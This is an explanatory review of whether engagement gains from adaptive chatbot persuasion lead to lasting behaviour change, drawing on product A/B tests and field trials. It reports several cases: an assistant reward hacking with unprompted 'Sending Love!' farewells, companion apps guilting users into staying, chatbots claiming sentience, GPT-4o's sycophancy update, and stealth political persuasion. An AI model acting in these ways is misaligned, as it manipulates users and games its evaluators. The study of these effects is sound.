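# Do short-term engagement gains from adaptive persuasion lead to lasting changes in behaviour?

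## Engagement, persuasion and lasting behaviour change defined

Adaptive persuasion means trying to influence a person while adjusting the approach to their replies, data or past responses. Good salespeople and doctors have always done it. Chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals) do it cheaply and with millions of people at once, and the companies that run them can tune the conversations so that users write more, stay longer or agree more often. These gains often appear within minutes or days. It is a separate question whether people behave differently weeks or months later, especially once the system stops prompting them. Most experiments do not test this. Wardle, Brown and Scales point out in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (2026) that studies in this field usually measure short-term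 changes in attitude.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that asks people about their day and encourages them to walk more. It releases a new version, and the average conversation grows from four minutes to eight. The company can see this on its dashboard within a week, but the dashboard doesn't include step counts. Nobody knows whether people walk more with the new version than they would have with the old one, or whether any extra walking would continue after they stopped using the chatbot.

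### From a longer chat to a lasting habit

The company could measure any of the following, listed roughly in the order in which a product manager would hope each leads to the next.

1. Engagement in a session: use of the product, in messages, minutes, sessions or reactions such as a thumbs-up. The new coach has its gain here.
2. Retention: whether a user is still active in the product after a set number of days.
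3. Attitude: whether the user thinks better of walking.
4. Intention: whether she plans to walk to work on Thursday.
5. A single act: whether she does walk to work on Thursday.
6. Repeated behaviour while the system is running: her daily steps over some weeks, with the coach still sending reminders.
7. Behaviour after withdrawal, the planned removal of the system: her daily steps with no coach at all.

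Lasting behaviour change is a difference in what people do that the system causes and that remains after it stops prompting them. Only the seventh measurement can show this difference.

Definitions of engagement and retention vary. A common definition of engagement, from Perski and colleagues' review *Conceptualising engagement with digital behaviour change interventions*, includes the user's attention, interest and affect as well as the amount of use. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a chatbot for sports data, uses a strict definition of retention, counting only users who return exactly seven days after their first active day.

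A gain at one step does not establish a gain at the next, because the same people can score high on both for a reason unrelated to the product. Keen walkers, for example, may well chat longest with a walking coach. If a new version lengthens everyone's chats by adding small talk, it raises engagement without affecting whatever makes the keen walkers walk. Longer chats may even be a bad sign, since people also spend longer talking to a coach that keeps misunderstanding them. *Engaging Users in the Behavior Change Process*, a feasibility study of a health app, notes that longer use can be a symptom of poor usability.

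Some evidence links engagement to retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that users came back a median of about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. This is a correlation, and the same analysis found that shallow, high-volume browsing was often a misleading signal of who would stay.

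The evidence that greater use changes behaviour is weaker. The nearest real counterpart to the walking coach is Bloom, an iPhone app for physical activity with an LLM coach. Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, randomly assigned 54 people to the full app or a version without the LLM for four weeks. The LLM group spent 5.6 times as long in the app. Their daily steps rose by an estimated 692 fewer than the other group's, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 432. This estimate is too imprecise to tell a real disadvantage from chance, but it gives no sign that the extra time in the app led to more steps. The LLM group's agreement that their current activity was good for their health rose more, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.8 in the other group. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, a six-week study by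 Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), participants often rated the coach without empathy as more engaging, but their steps rose more with the more empathetic versions. The study had only 13 participants, so this is at most a hint.

Attitudes, intentions and actions can also change separately. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), intentions to eat better rose after a talk with a chatbot although knowledge and perceptions of the health risk barely changed, so intentions can change without a prior change in attitude. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026) that effects on attitudes and on actions can even be uncorrelated. Repeating an action can also take much more effort than doing it once, as with a month of walks in the rain compared with one walk on a fine day.

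The largest gap for this question is between how people behave with the coach and how they behave without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people over four weeks as they judged whether items were true or false. Their accuracy with AI support did not carry over to the items they later judged alone. *Contrasting Perspectives on Engagement Across Three Digital Behavior Change Interventions* (2026) cites research in which people quickly relapsed into old habits once they stopped monitoring themselves.

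Not everyone has to follow this order, though. *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change*, the recommendations of an international workshop, observes that a single in-depth session may be enough to start a habit in some people, while others need brief prompts for as long as they want the behaviour. A user who leaves the walking coach after a week may have stopped walking, or may no longer need the coach. A coach whose effect ends when people stop using it has not produced lasting change, but it can still be worth keeping.

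### Whose goal, and which behaviour

*The recent history and near future of digital health* uses two terms from Cole-Lewis and colleagues: "little e" engagement is with the interface, and "big E" engagement is with the target behaviour, such as physical activity. Opening an app every morning is a behaviour, and a company may care about it more than any other, but it is seldom the target behaviour. The two kinds of engagement are clearly different for the walking coach, but they nearly coincide for a meditation app, because a session with the app is a session of meditation. The continued use that *MindfulAgents* (2026) recorded for a personalised meditation system is therefore much closer to the outcome that matters.

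Lasting change can also be something the user never wanted. People who download a walking coach presumably want to walk more, but the participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) had not asked to be persuaded. For eight weeks, a general-purpose chatbot inserted arguments against their position on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) into ordinary conversations. If this had changed their votes for years, it would count as lasting change by the definition above. Heavier use can also be something the user never wanted. In the chat logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), messages expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would run more than twice as long, which would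 register as high engagement.

### How a system adapts

"Adaptive" covers several mechanisms that work on different timescales. Within a conversation, it means that each reply depends on the last few messages. For example, if a user mentions a sore knee, the coach might propose a shorter route. *DiPS* (2026) studies this kind of adaptation in emergency evacuations, where one resident doubts the danger and another cannot bear to leave the house. At each turn, the system chooses from several persuasion policies the one that suits the dialogue so far.

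Personalisation from stored data uses older information about the user. For example, a coach may record that a user ignores evening reminders but responds to praise. *MERIT* (2026) builds such a memory for sales dialogues, tracking which strategies worked with each user over time, without changing the underlying model.

Optimisation across many users changes the system for everybody. The company compares thousands of conversations, finds which replies did best on some score, and steers the coach towards them. This alone is not adaptive persuasion, since it could produce one script for everyone, but in practice it often determines how the system adapts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies by how much it predicts they will shift opinion.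 The chatbot then sent the highest-scoring of at least twelve candidates at each turn. This added 2.32 points on a 100-point opinion scale for open-source models and 0.63 for models that their developers had already tuned heavily. Using information about the individual user added 0.43.

Optimisation increases whatever the score rewards. Hackenburg and Tappin's team rewarded opinion change and got more of it, so if the walking-coach company rewards minutes, it should expect an increase in minutes.

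### The effect at time t and the persistence ratio

The causal effect of a system at time t is the difference between the average outcome with the system and the average outcome without it, both at time t:

effect(t) = average with the system at t − average without the system at t

No one can observe the same person both with and without the new coach, so a trial compares two groups. It also needs to specify what "without" means, because comparing the new coach with the old one measures a different effect from comparing it with no coach. More generally, *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) defines what an interaction leaves in a person as the difference between two histories of use at a stated time afterwards, and the second history can also include AI.

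The persistence ratio then says how much of the immediate effect is left:

persistence ratio = effect(t) / effect(0)

Time 0 is the end of the conversation in a one-off experiment. For a programme it can be the last week before withdrawal. Here are invented figures for the walking coach against no coach, in average steps a day:

| | Before the trial | Last week with the coach | 12 weeks after withdrawal |
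|---|---|---|---|
| Coach group | 6,000 | 7,000 | 6,500 |
| Comparison group | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,250 |
| Effect | 0 | 1,000 | 250 |

The ratio is 250 / 1,000, or 0.25, because the coach group keeps 500 of its 1,000 extra steps, but the comparison group also walks 250 steps more by then, perhaps because summer has come. Someone who looked only at the coach group would report that half the gain had lasted. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that an effect can shrink because the comparison group changes. Here the effect fell by 750 steps, 500 because the coach group walked less and 250 because the comparison group walked more.

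Measured ratios range widely. In a side test, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The difference in attitude was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, a ratio of 0.60. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 14% of the AI's immediate effect remained at follow-up. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.02 after 14 days and calls it a "retention ratio", which is unrelated to product retention. All these figures measure changes in what people think rather than in their behaviour.

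The ratio can be high even when the effect is small. A coach that adds 100 steps at first and 90 later has a ratio of 0.9, but those 90 extra steps are fewer than the 250 in the table. When effect(0) is close to zero, chance alone can give the ratio almost any value. Both effects must also be on the same outcome, so the ratio cannot combine minutes of chat at time 0 with steps at week 12.

### Reading a trial

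Randomisation means that chance decides who gets the system. This makes the groups alike on average in motivation, weather and everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would explain must come from the system. Comparing the coach's March users with its February users would not separate the effect of the new version from the effect of spring. *Sports Agent* has this problem. Seven-day retention was 2.39 times as high for the improved system, but the baseline figure dates from July and the new one from October, when the sports calendar is quite different.

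An adaptive system gives no two people the same words, so Wardle and colleagues ask what counts as the treatment in a study of such a system. For estimating an average effect, the treatment can be defined as access to a given version of the system, with its instructions, whatever conversations follow.

An active control is a comparison group that gets similar contact with a system that does not try to persuade. Wearing a step counter and answering daily questions may get people to walk more whatever the coach says, and a control chatbot that talks about cooking would have the same effect. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the control group a conversation on a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics. In the Bloom trial, people across both groups walked 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. Without the comparison group, readers might have credited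 the LLM with that increase. The comparison group was not strictly an active control, since its app also set plans and sent reminders, so the trial tested what the LLM added to a working activity app.

The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as randomised, whether or not people received the treatment. In the stealth experiment, 40% of the treated group never encountered the subject of basic income, but Velez and colleagues still included them in the analysis. Leaving them out would undo the randomisation, because people who discuss money with a chatbot differ from people who don't. The intention-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Assignment to the treatment raised the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, and dividing the effect by that increase gives about 0.068 standard deviations for the people the treatment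 reached. The smaller number is the relevant one for a regulator asking what happens if a company switches such a system on.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 40% of the comparison group and 50% of the coach group reach 7,000 steps a day, the effect is 10 percentage points, although the share reaching the goal is 25% higher. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from one another. If it is 3,000 steps, an effect of 1,000 steps is a third of a standard deviation. Standard deviations let researchers compare outcomes on different scales but hide what an effect amounts to in practice, so it helps when a study gives both units. Velez and colleagues report that their effect of 0.034 standard deviations corresponds to 1 percentage point of support for a monthly payment of $1,500, and that the 0.36 from a single openly persuasive conversation corresponds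 to 21 percentage points.

Attrition is dropout before the final measurement, and it is worst in long follow-ups. It distorts results most when it is differential, meaning that it differs between the groups. Suppose each group in the table has 500 people, and 150 of the coach group, who have gone back to 5,000 steps a day, are embarrassed and stop sending data. The remaining 350 average about 7,140. If nobody leaves the comparison group, the effect at twelve weeks appears to be almost 900 steps instead of 250, and the persistence ratio appears to be about 0.9. Equal dropout rates are reassuring but don't rule out bias, since different kinds of people may have left each group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found similar return rates for its AI and human persuaders in three studies, but still recalculated the result under less favourable assumptions about the people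 who had not come back.

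## Product experiments that raise engagement

Companies that run chatbots routinely carry out randomised trials, called A/B tests, to compare how people use the current version of the product with how they use a new one. Many of these tests include far more people than a trial of behaviour change could afford to enrol. They leave little doubt that a company can tune a chatbot so that people use it more. They also show that, even within the product, one measure of use can be a poor guide to another.

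### Tuning a chatbot on its users' reactions

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tuned GPT-J, the model behind these chatbots. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards, so the results are dated. The procedure is still used, with variations, and has four steps.

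1. Log reactions. The app records what users do after each reply: whether they write again, whether they ask for a different reply, how many stars they give. Chai's log held 50 million partial conversations, and nobody had to label them by hand.
2. Train a reward model to estimate how likely the user is to react well to a possible reply. In one version, "well" meant that the user wrote again and did not ask for a different reply.
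3. Favour the replies that score well. Chai's system sent the best of four candidates at each turn, the method that Hackenburg and Tappin's team later used for political persuasion. A company can also train the chatbot itself until it tends to write such replies, which is reinforcement learning.
4. Compare versions on live users. Chai first measured the average length of conversations over about twelve hours. Versions that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day test of retention, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

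No one has to define a good conversation at any step. Engagement also responds to factors unrelated to persuasion. When Irvine and colleagues delayed every reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

### Longer conversations and returning users at Chai

The headline results were conversations up to 70% longer and a rise in retention of more than 30%. The paper's abstract presents the second gain as a consequence of the first, but the 30-day test doesn't bear this out. It compared three reward models, each trained to predict a different reaction, with a chatbot that had no reward model:

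| Reaction that the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that raised retention by 30% made conversations 17% longer, not 70%. The version that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, and the one that barely lengthened them had twice that effect. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Still, a company that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the version that raised retention least. One plausible reason is that a request for a different reply is a sign of irritation, and people return to a product that irritates them less, whether or not they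 stay longer each time.

These percentages are relative, so a 30% gain could mean 13 active users in every 100 instead of 10.

The gain in retention also grew over the month, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. The reward model was still selecting replies on day 30, so the test doesn't show whether the gain would last without it.

### A higher start and a slower decline

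A later paper from the company, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, fitted a curve to how engagement fades:

E(t) = αt^γ

Here E(t) is the share of a group of new users who are using the chatbot around time t. The number α is the share at t = 1, and γ says how fast the share falls. Since people drift away, γ is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the slower the decline. Dividing the curve of a test group by the curve of the control group and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

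log r(t) = Δα + Δγ log t

In this formula r(t) is the ratio of the two groups' engagement, Δα is the difference between the logarithms of their starting levels, and Δγ is the difference between their exponents. A company can therefore plot the ratio on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line, whose intercept gives the initial gain and whose slope gives the gain in persistence.

The two gains can favour different products. In this invented example, one new version attracts more people on the first day and the other loses them more slowly:

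| | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version (α = 20%, γ = −0.5) | 20.0% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Higher start (α = 26%, γ = −0.5) | 26.0% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Slower decline (α = 20%, γ = −0.4) | 20.0% | 9.2% | 5.1% |

The version with the higher start stays 30% ahead of the current version throughout. The version with the slower decline starts level with the current version, overtakes the higher-start version after about two weeks, and is 40% ahead of the current version by day 30. A company that cares about engagement over the month would pick the wrong version if it relied on a seven-day test.

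Lu and colleagues tested a system on Chai's app that picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Over 30 days it beat a version running on OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and its engagement started highest and declined most slowly. The retention results were mixed. Vicuna, one of the three small models, started with much lower retention than the others when used alone, but then lost users more slowly than the combined system.

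Neither number shows what people would do if the chatbot disappeared. The exponent γ describes how quickly people leave a product that is still available and still designed to keep them. A chatbot's appeal can fade within four weeks, and a slow fade is good for the company, but it isn't evidence of a lasting change in behaviour.

### Love reactions at Meta

Users of Meta's assistant can give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and then used it to train the assistant. Only about one in a thousand replies gets a heart, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had one.

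The training combined scores for helpfulness, safety and Love. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight for Love was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The baseline received about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies, the moderate version about 110 (9.7% more) and the aggressive version about 128 (28% more).

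The 28% gain is well beyond chance, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. Han and colleagues calculated its margin of error as if every prompt came from a different person, and even so the range nearly includes zero. Since one person can give many hearts, the true margin is probably wider.

Alongside these gains, the helpfulness score fell by 4% in the moderate version and by 16% in the aggressive one. Both versions also asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The assistant became more cheerful and said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one. In the training data, such replies were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, because people often give one as they leave. The aggressive version wrote farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", sometimes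 turn after turn, to people who had shown no wish to go. Researchers call this reward hacking, or raising a score with a trick rather than with better replies. The farewells may even have reduced engagement in the ordinary sense, since they ended conversations.

Meta chose Love reactions (hearts) partly because they seemed to predict retention. Among users in general, those whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but the result is still a correlation. People who like the assistant give hearts and come back, but getting someone to give an extra heart need not make them like it more. The live test assigned versions at random, so it could have settled whether increasing hearts also increases retention, but Han and colleagues report only the rate of hearts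 from that test, not retention.

The effects are also small. The aggressive version raised the rate of hearts by 0.028 percentage points. If the first-day share counts hearts per reply, a gain of that size would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%, even if the whole correlation were causal.

### Product experiments published in 2026

Meta has since published a much longer series of tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta ran seven-day A/B tests on eight of these versions, and seven raised engagement. It measured breadth, the average share of days on which a user was active, and depth, the amount of use among people who used the characters at all. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

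Depth can rise even when nobody chats for longer, because it leaves out people who stayed away. Suppose half of a product's users chat for 2 minutes and half for 20, an average of 11. If a new version drives away half of the light users and changes nothing else, the average among those who remain is 14 minutes, a 27% rise in depth. Breadth would fall in this case, so it matters that Nie and colleagues report both measures and that the two usually rose together.

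Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies above its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons, the highest rate in the series. But breadth hardly changed, and measured depth fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had optimised the chatbot too heavily for an imperfect score, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

Meta also decided not to train directly on predicted user reactions, for reasons that fit the Love experiment closely. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. They seldom give one to a clarifying question, even if it leads to the answer they wanted, so a model that predicts thumbs-up favours long answers over questions. Meta still aimed for engagement, but its main reward came instead from trained annotators who judged which of two replies was more engaging,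 which made the score harder to game.

Engagement on the product rose strongly over the nine months after launch, though Nie and colleagues caution that the new models were not the only cause. Each test was a separate one-week comparison between a version and the one before it, so the tests cannot show how using an improved model for nine months affects people.

ByteDance, the company behind the Doubao chatbot, ran a longer test, and it shows how much of a gain can disappear between a click and a habit. About 20% of the people who opened its chatbot left without writing anything. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents*, therefore built a system that offers each user a few opening questions based on summaries of earlier conversations. It learned from which suggestions people took up and how many sessions followed. In an A/B test of more than a month, clicks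 on the suggestions rose by 9.4%. The number of days on which people were active rose by 0.18%. (The abstract prints these figures as 94.25% and 1.84%, but the results table gives them in parts per thousand.)

Both effects are statistically significant, and a 0.18% gain is valuable with hundreds of millions of users. But the relative gain in clicks was about fifty times the gain in active days. The share of visits that led to a conversation rose by only 0.13%, so most people who clicked on a better suggestion would presumably have typed something anyway.

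In *Sports Agent*'s comparison of July with October, the share of users active on at least three days was 2.27 times as high with the improved system. The largest gain in breadth in Meta's randomised experiments was 8.8%, which adds to the doubts about that comparison, though the products and measures differ.

Live tests are slow, so companies also try to predict their results. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, trained a classifier on another Meta assistant to estimate from a reply whether the user would return within six hours. They compared its predictions with seven-day engagement in A/B tests. In eight later experiments, the classifier's raw score yielded 72 firm predictions about which of two versions would do better. Only 24 were right and 31 were wrong, while the live results for the other 17 were inconclusive. All 31 wrong predictions came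 from comparisons between models of different capability.

A formula that combined the score with other facts known before launch, including which model was more capable, made 75 firm predictions, of which 58 were right and none predicted an effect in the wrong direction. The company can therefore use six-hour results to predict seven-day results, but only with a correction learned from past experiments that measured both. It cannot learn such a correction for an outcome it never records, and a short-term measure must meet further conditions before it can stand in for a long-term one.

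### Messages that delay a goodbye

A chatbot can also raise engagement when the user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11% to 23%, and was higher in longer conversations.

The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the 1,200 replies. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, neediness, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this. The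 audit shows how the apps behave after a short chat with a new user, but not whether a company designed that behaviour or it emerged from the kind of training described above.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4, say goodbye, and receive one of six replies chosen at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies in a scene from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

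| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

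Every manipulative reply prolonged the conversation. De Freitas and colleagues put the largest increase at 14-fold, but the averages in the table give nearly 16-fold for messages and only about 6-fold for time. The multiple for messages is so large because people who got a neutral farewell sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply added a little over three messages and less than a minute and a half. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an established bond.

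The results suggest that the hint worked by making people curious, while manipulative replies in general also made people angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer, as if they were telling the chatbot off. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. These conclusions rest on ratings that people gave after the conversation, so the extra chat may have influenced them, but the transcripts are consistent with them. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about 75% repeated that they were leaving, and many were simply being polite, though a dashboard would count all of their messages as engagement.

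Three of the five manipulative replies clearly raised the intention to leave the app. The needy reply, for example, raised it from 46 to 70. This suggests that such replies keep people in the app longer at first but lose customers later. However, De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether anyone left. Their participants were imagining an app to which they had no attachment, and intentions don't reliably predict actions. The most effective reply, the hint, didn't raise the intention to leave at all. If the same is true of real departures, a company that tracked them would see no reason to stop using the hint.

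*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found related patterns outside the laboratory, though without random assignment. Conversations tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient or told the user that something was of grand significance. Such messages may prolong conversations, or they may appear in conversations that were already intense.

### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

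The best-known failure of a short-term test involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic in that it not only flattered people but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

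The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual A/B test with a small number of users, looking at ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive evaluations and A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision.

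People did like the answers at the time, and the A/B test probably measured that correctly. It didn't measure whether the model was encouraging them to do things they would regret, and a rating given seconds after a reply cannot show that. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would be an improvement, but satisfaction is still an opinion about the product, and a user can remain satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with all her bad decisions.

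### Use inside the product and behaviour outside it

The A/B tests show that tuning on user reactions can increase use for as long as a week or a month, by between a fraction of a per cent and about 30% depending on the measure. The company measures these effects through the product, so someone who chats on the bus and someone who chats instead of sleeping count as equally engaged. Li and colleagues write of their own target, "Engagement is not user welfare", and add that a return within six hours may mean that the assistant was useful, or that it was not and the user had to try again.

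None of these experiments recorded what people did elsewhere, such as whether they walked more, spent less or saw their friends. The companies also didn't report returning both groups to the same version and continuing to measure use, which would at least have shown whether the extra use continued after the tuning ended. OpenAI's rollback came closest to such a test, since it removed the persuasive version from everybody within about a day. But everybody had received that version, so there was no untreated group for comparison, and OpenAI published nothing about what people who had followed the version's advice did next.

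## Why behaviour might persist or revert after the persuasion stops

Experiments outside AI have isolated the effects of ending an intervention better than OpenAI's rollback could. Researchers persuaded or paid a randomly chosen group to behave differently, stopped, and kept measuring that group and a comparison group. Most of the effect disappeared within two months in some experiments but remained after more than two years in others. Several theories could explain this range, and they predict different outcomes when the prompts stop.

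### Five accounts of what follows withdrawal

Suppose the walking coach adds 1,000 steps a day and the company then shuts it down.

If the coach has built habits, some of the extra walking should continue. People who repeat an action in the same setting come to do it with little thought, and the setting starts to prompt it. Someone who has walked home through the park for two months may carry on because leaving the office now prompts her to go that way. Her steps should still fall at first, since the reminders produced part of the gain, and the rest of the gain should then fade slowly. More of it should last if she has repeated the walk more often, but a new job or a house move should undo much of it. If the cue was the buzz of the phone, shutting down the coach also removes the cue.

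The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, describes how persuasion changes attitudes. People sometimes weigh the merits of an argument and sometimes rely on shortcuts, such as how confident the speaker sounds. Petty and Cacioppo argued that attitudes formed through careful thought last longer, withstand counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better. If they are right, a single conversation could have a lasting effect, as long as it made the user think carefully about the arguments. Experiments on conversations, including one that compared AI and human persuaders after ten months, test this idea more directly than the programmes in this section.

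A third possibility is that the gain came mostly from novelty. If so, it should shrink while the coach is still running, and little of it would be left to lose when the coach is withdrawn. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026), a study of AI-based fitness nudges, cites a ten-month field study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week. This figure measures retention rather than exercise.

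People may also resist pressure they notice, which psychologists call reactance. A user might obey a nagging coach for a month and then walk less than she did before the coaching began. Economists have studied a similar effect, called crowding out, in which someone who exercises for pleasure is paid to do it, begins to see it as work, and loses interest when the pay ends. Either effect could make the persistence ratio negative.

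The last account concerns self-control. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person as having one system that acts on impulse and another that looks ahead. A platform that optimises for use may favour content that appeals to the impulsive system, even when the person would be better off with less of it. This resembles the separation of liking from wanting that researchers have studied in chatbot users. If impulse was keeping people on the product, they should not miss it much once it is gone, unless something equally tempting replaces it.

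The same weakness works against exercise, because the effort comes today and the benefit comes later. A temporary push can get people past the initial difficulty of joining a gym or finding a route. But exercising still takes effort every evening, so many people are likely to relapse unless they have some way to commit themselves to continuing.

These accounts don't exclude one another. Habit and crowding out, for example, could operate in the same person and cancel out.

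### A simple model of habit

Two equations are enough to show how a habit could outlast the prompts that created it:

x(t) = p + hS(t)

S(t+1) = (1 − δ)S(t) + δx(t)

A person's extra walking in week t, x(t), is measured in minutes a day relative to their baseline. The prompts directly produce p minutes of it, and p is zero when there are no prompts. The habit stock, S(t), is a running average of past extra walking that gives the most weight to recent weeks. The number h measures how strongly the stock affects present behaviour, and δ measures how quickly the stock changes.

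Let p = 10 minutes, h = 0.3 and δ = 0.1. In the first week there is no habit yet, so the gain is 10 minutes. The stock then rises to 1, which makes the next week's gain 10.3 minutes. The gain keeps growing until the stock stops changing, which happens when S equals x. The first equation then becomes x = p + hx, so:

x = p / (1 − h) = 10 / 0.7 ≈ 14.3 minutes

When the company withdraws the coach, p falls to zero but the stock is still 14.3, so the gain drops at once to 0.3 × 14.3, or about 4.3 minutes. After that, each week's stock is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 times the previous week's. The gain shrinks by 7% a week and halves about every 9.6 weeks.

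A shorter programme leaves less behind:

| Weeks with the coach | Gain in the last week with it | Gain in the first week without it | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.8 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 0.10 |
| 20 | 13.2 minutes | 3.3 minutes | 0.25 |
| Very many | 14.3 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 0.30 |

Doubling the strength of the prompts would double every gain in this table and leave the ratios unchanged. Running the programme for longer raises the ratio, but never above h.

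The model is crude because it treats everyone as average and has no threshold beyond which a habit sustains itself. Economists more often use a richer theory by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, in which past consumption of something can make consuming it now more rewarding, and people may take this into account when they decide.

### What remained after programmes ended

The largest of these experiments tested reports that the company Opower posts to households. The reports compare a household's electricity use with that of 100 similar homes nearby and include personal feedback and tailored tips, which makes them a simple form of adaptive persuasion. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 homes at three sites. Some homes never received reports. Others received them monthly or quarterly for about two years, after which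 the reports stopped for a random subset and continued for the rest.

Researchers have also often studied gyms, because entrance records show who came. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, ran two studies with students. In one, they promised students $100 for eight gym visits within four weeks. In the other, everyone received $175 for attending three health checks, but one group also had to make eight gym visits. Paying both groups equally separates the effect of the visits from the effect of having more money.

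Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012), in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, studied 1,000 employees of a large American company. They paid a random group $10 per gym visit, for up to three visits a week, over four weeks. They then offered about half of this group a commitment contract, in which people could stake their own money on not going more than 14 days without a visit during the next eight weeks. If they failed, their stake went to charity.

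Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, studied incentives to reduce engagement rather than increase it. For about three weeks, they paid a random group of American smartphone users to cut their time on social media, YouTube and web browsers.

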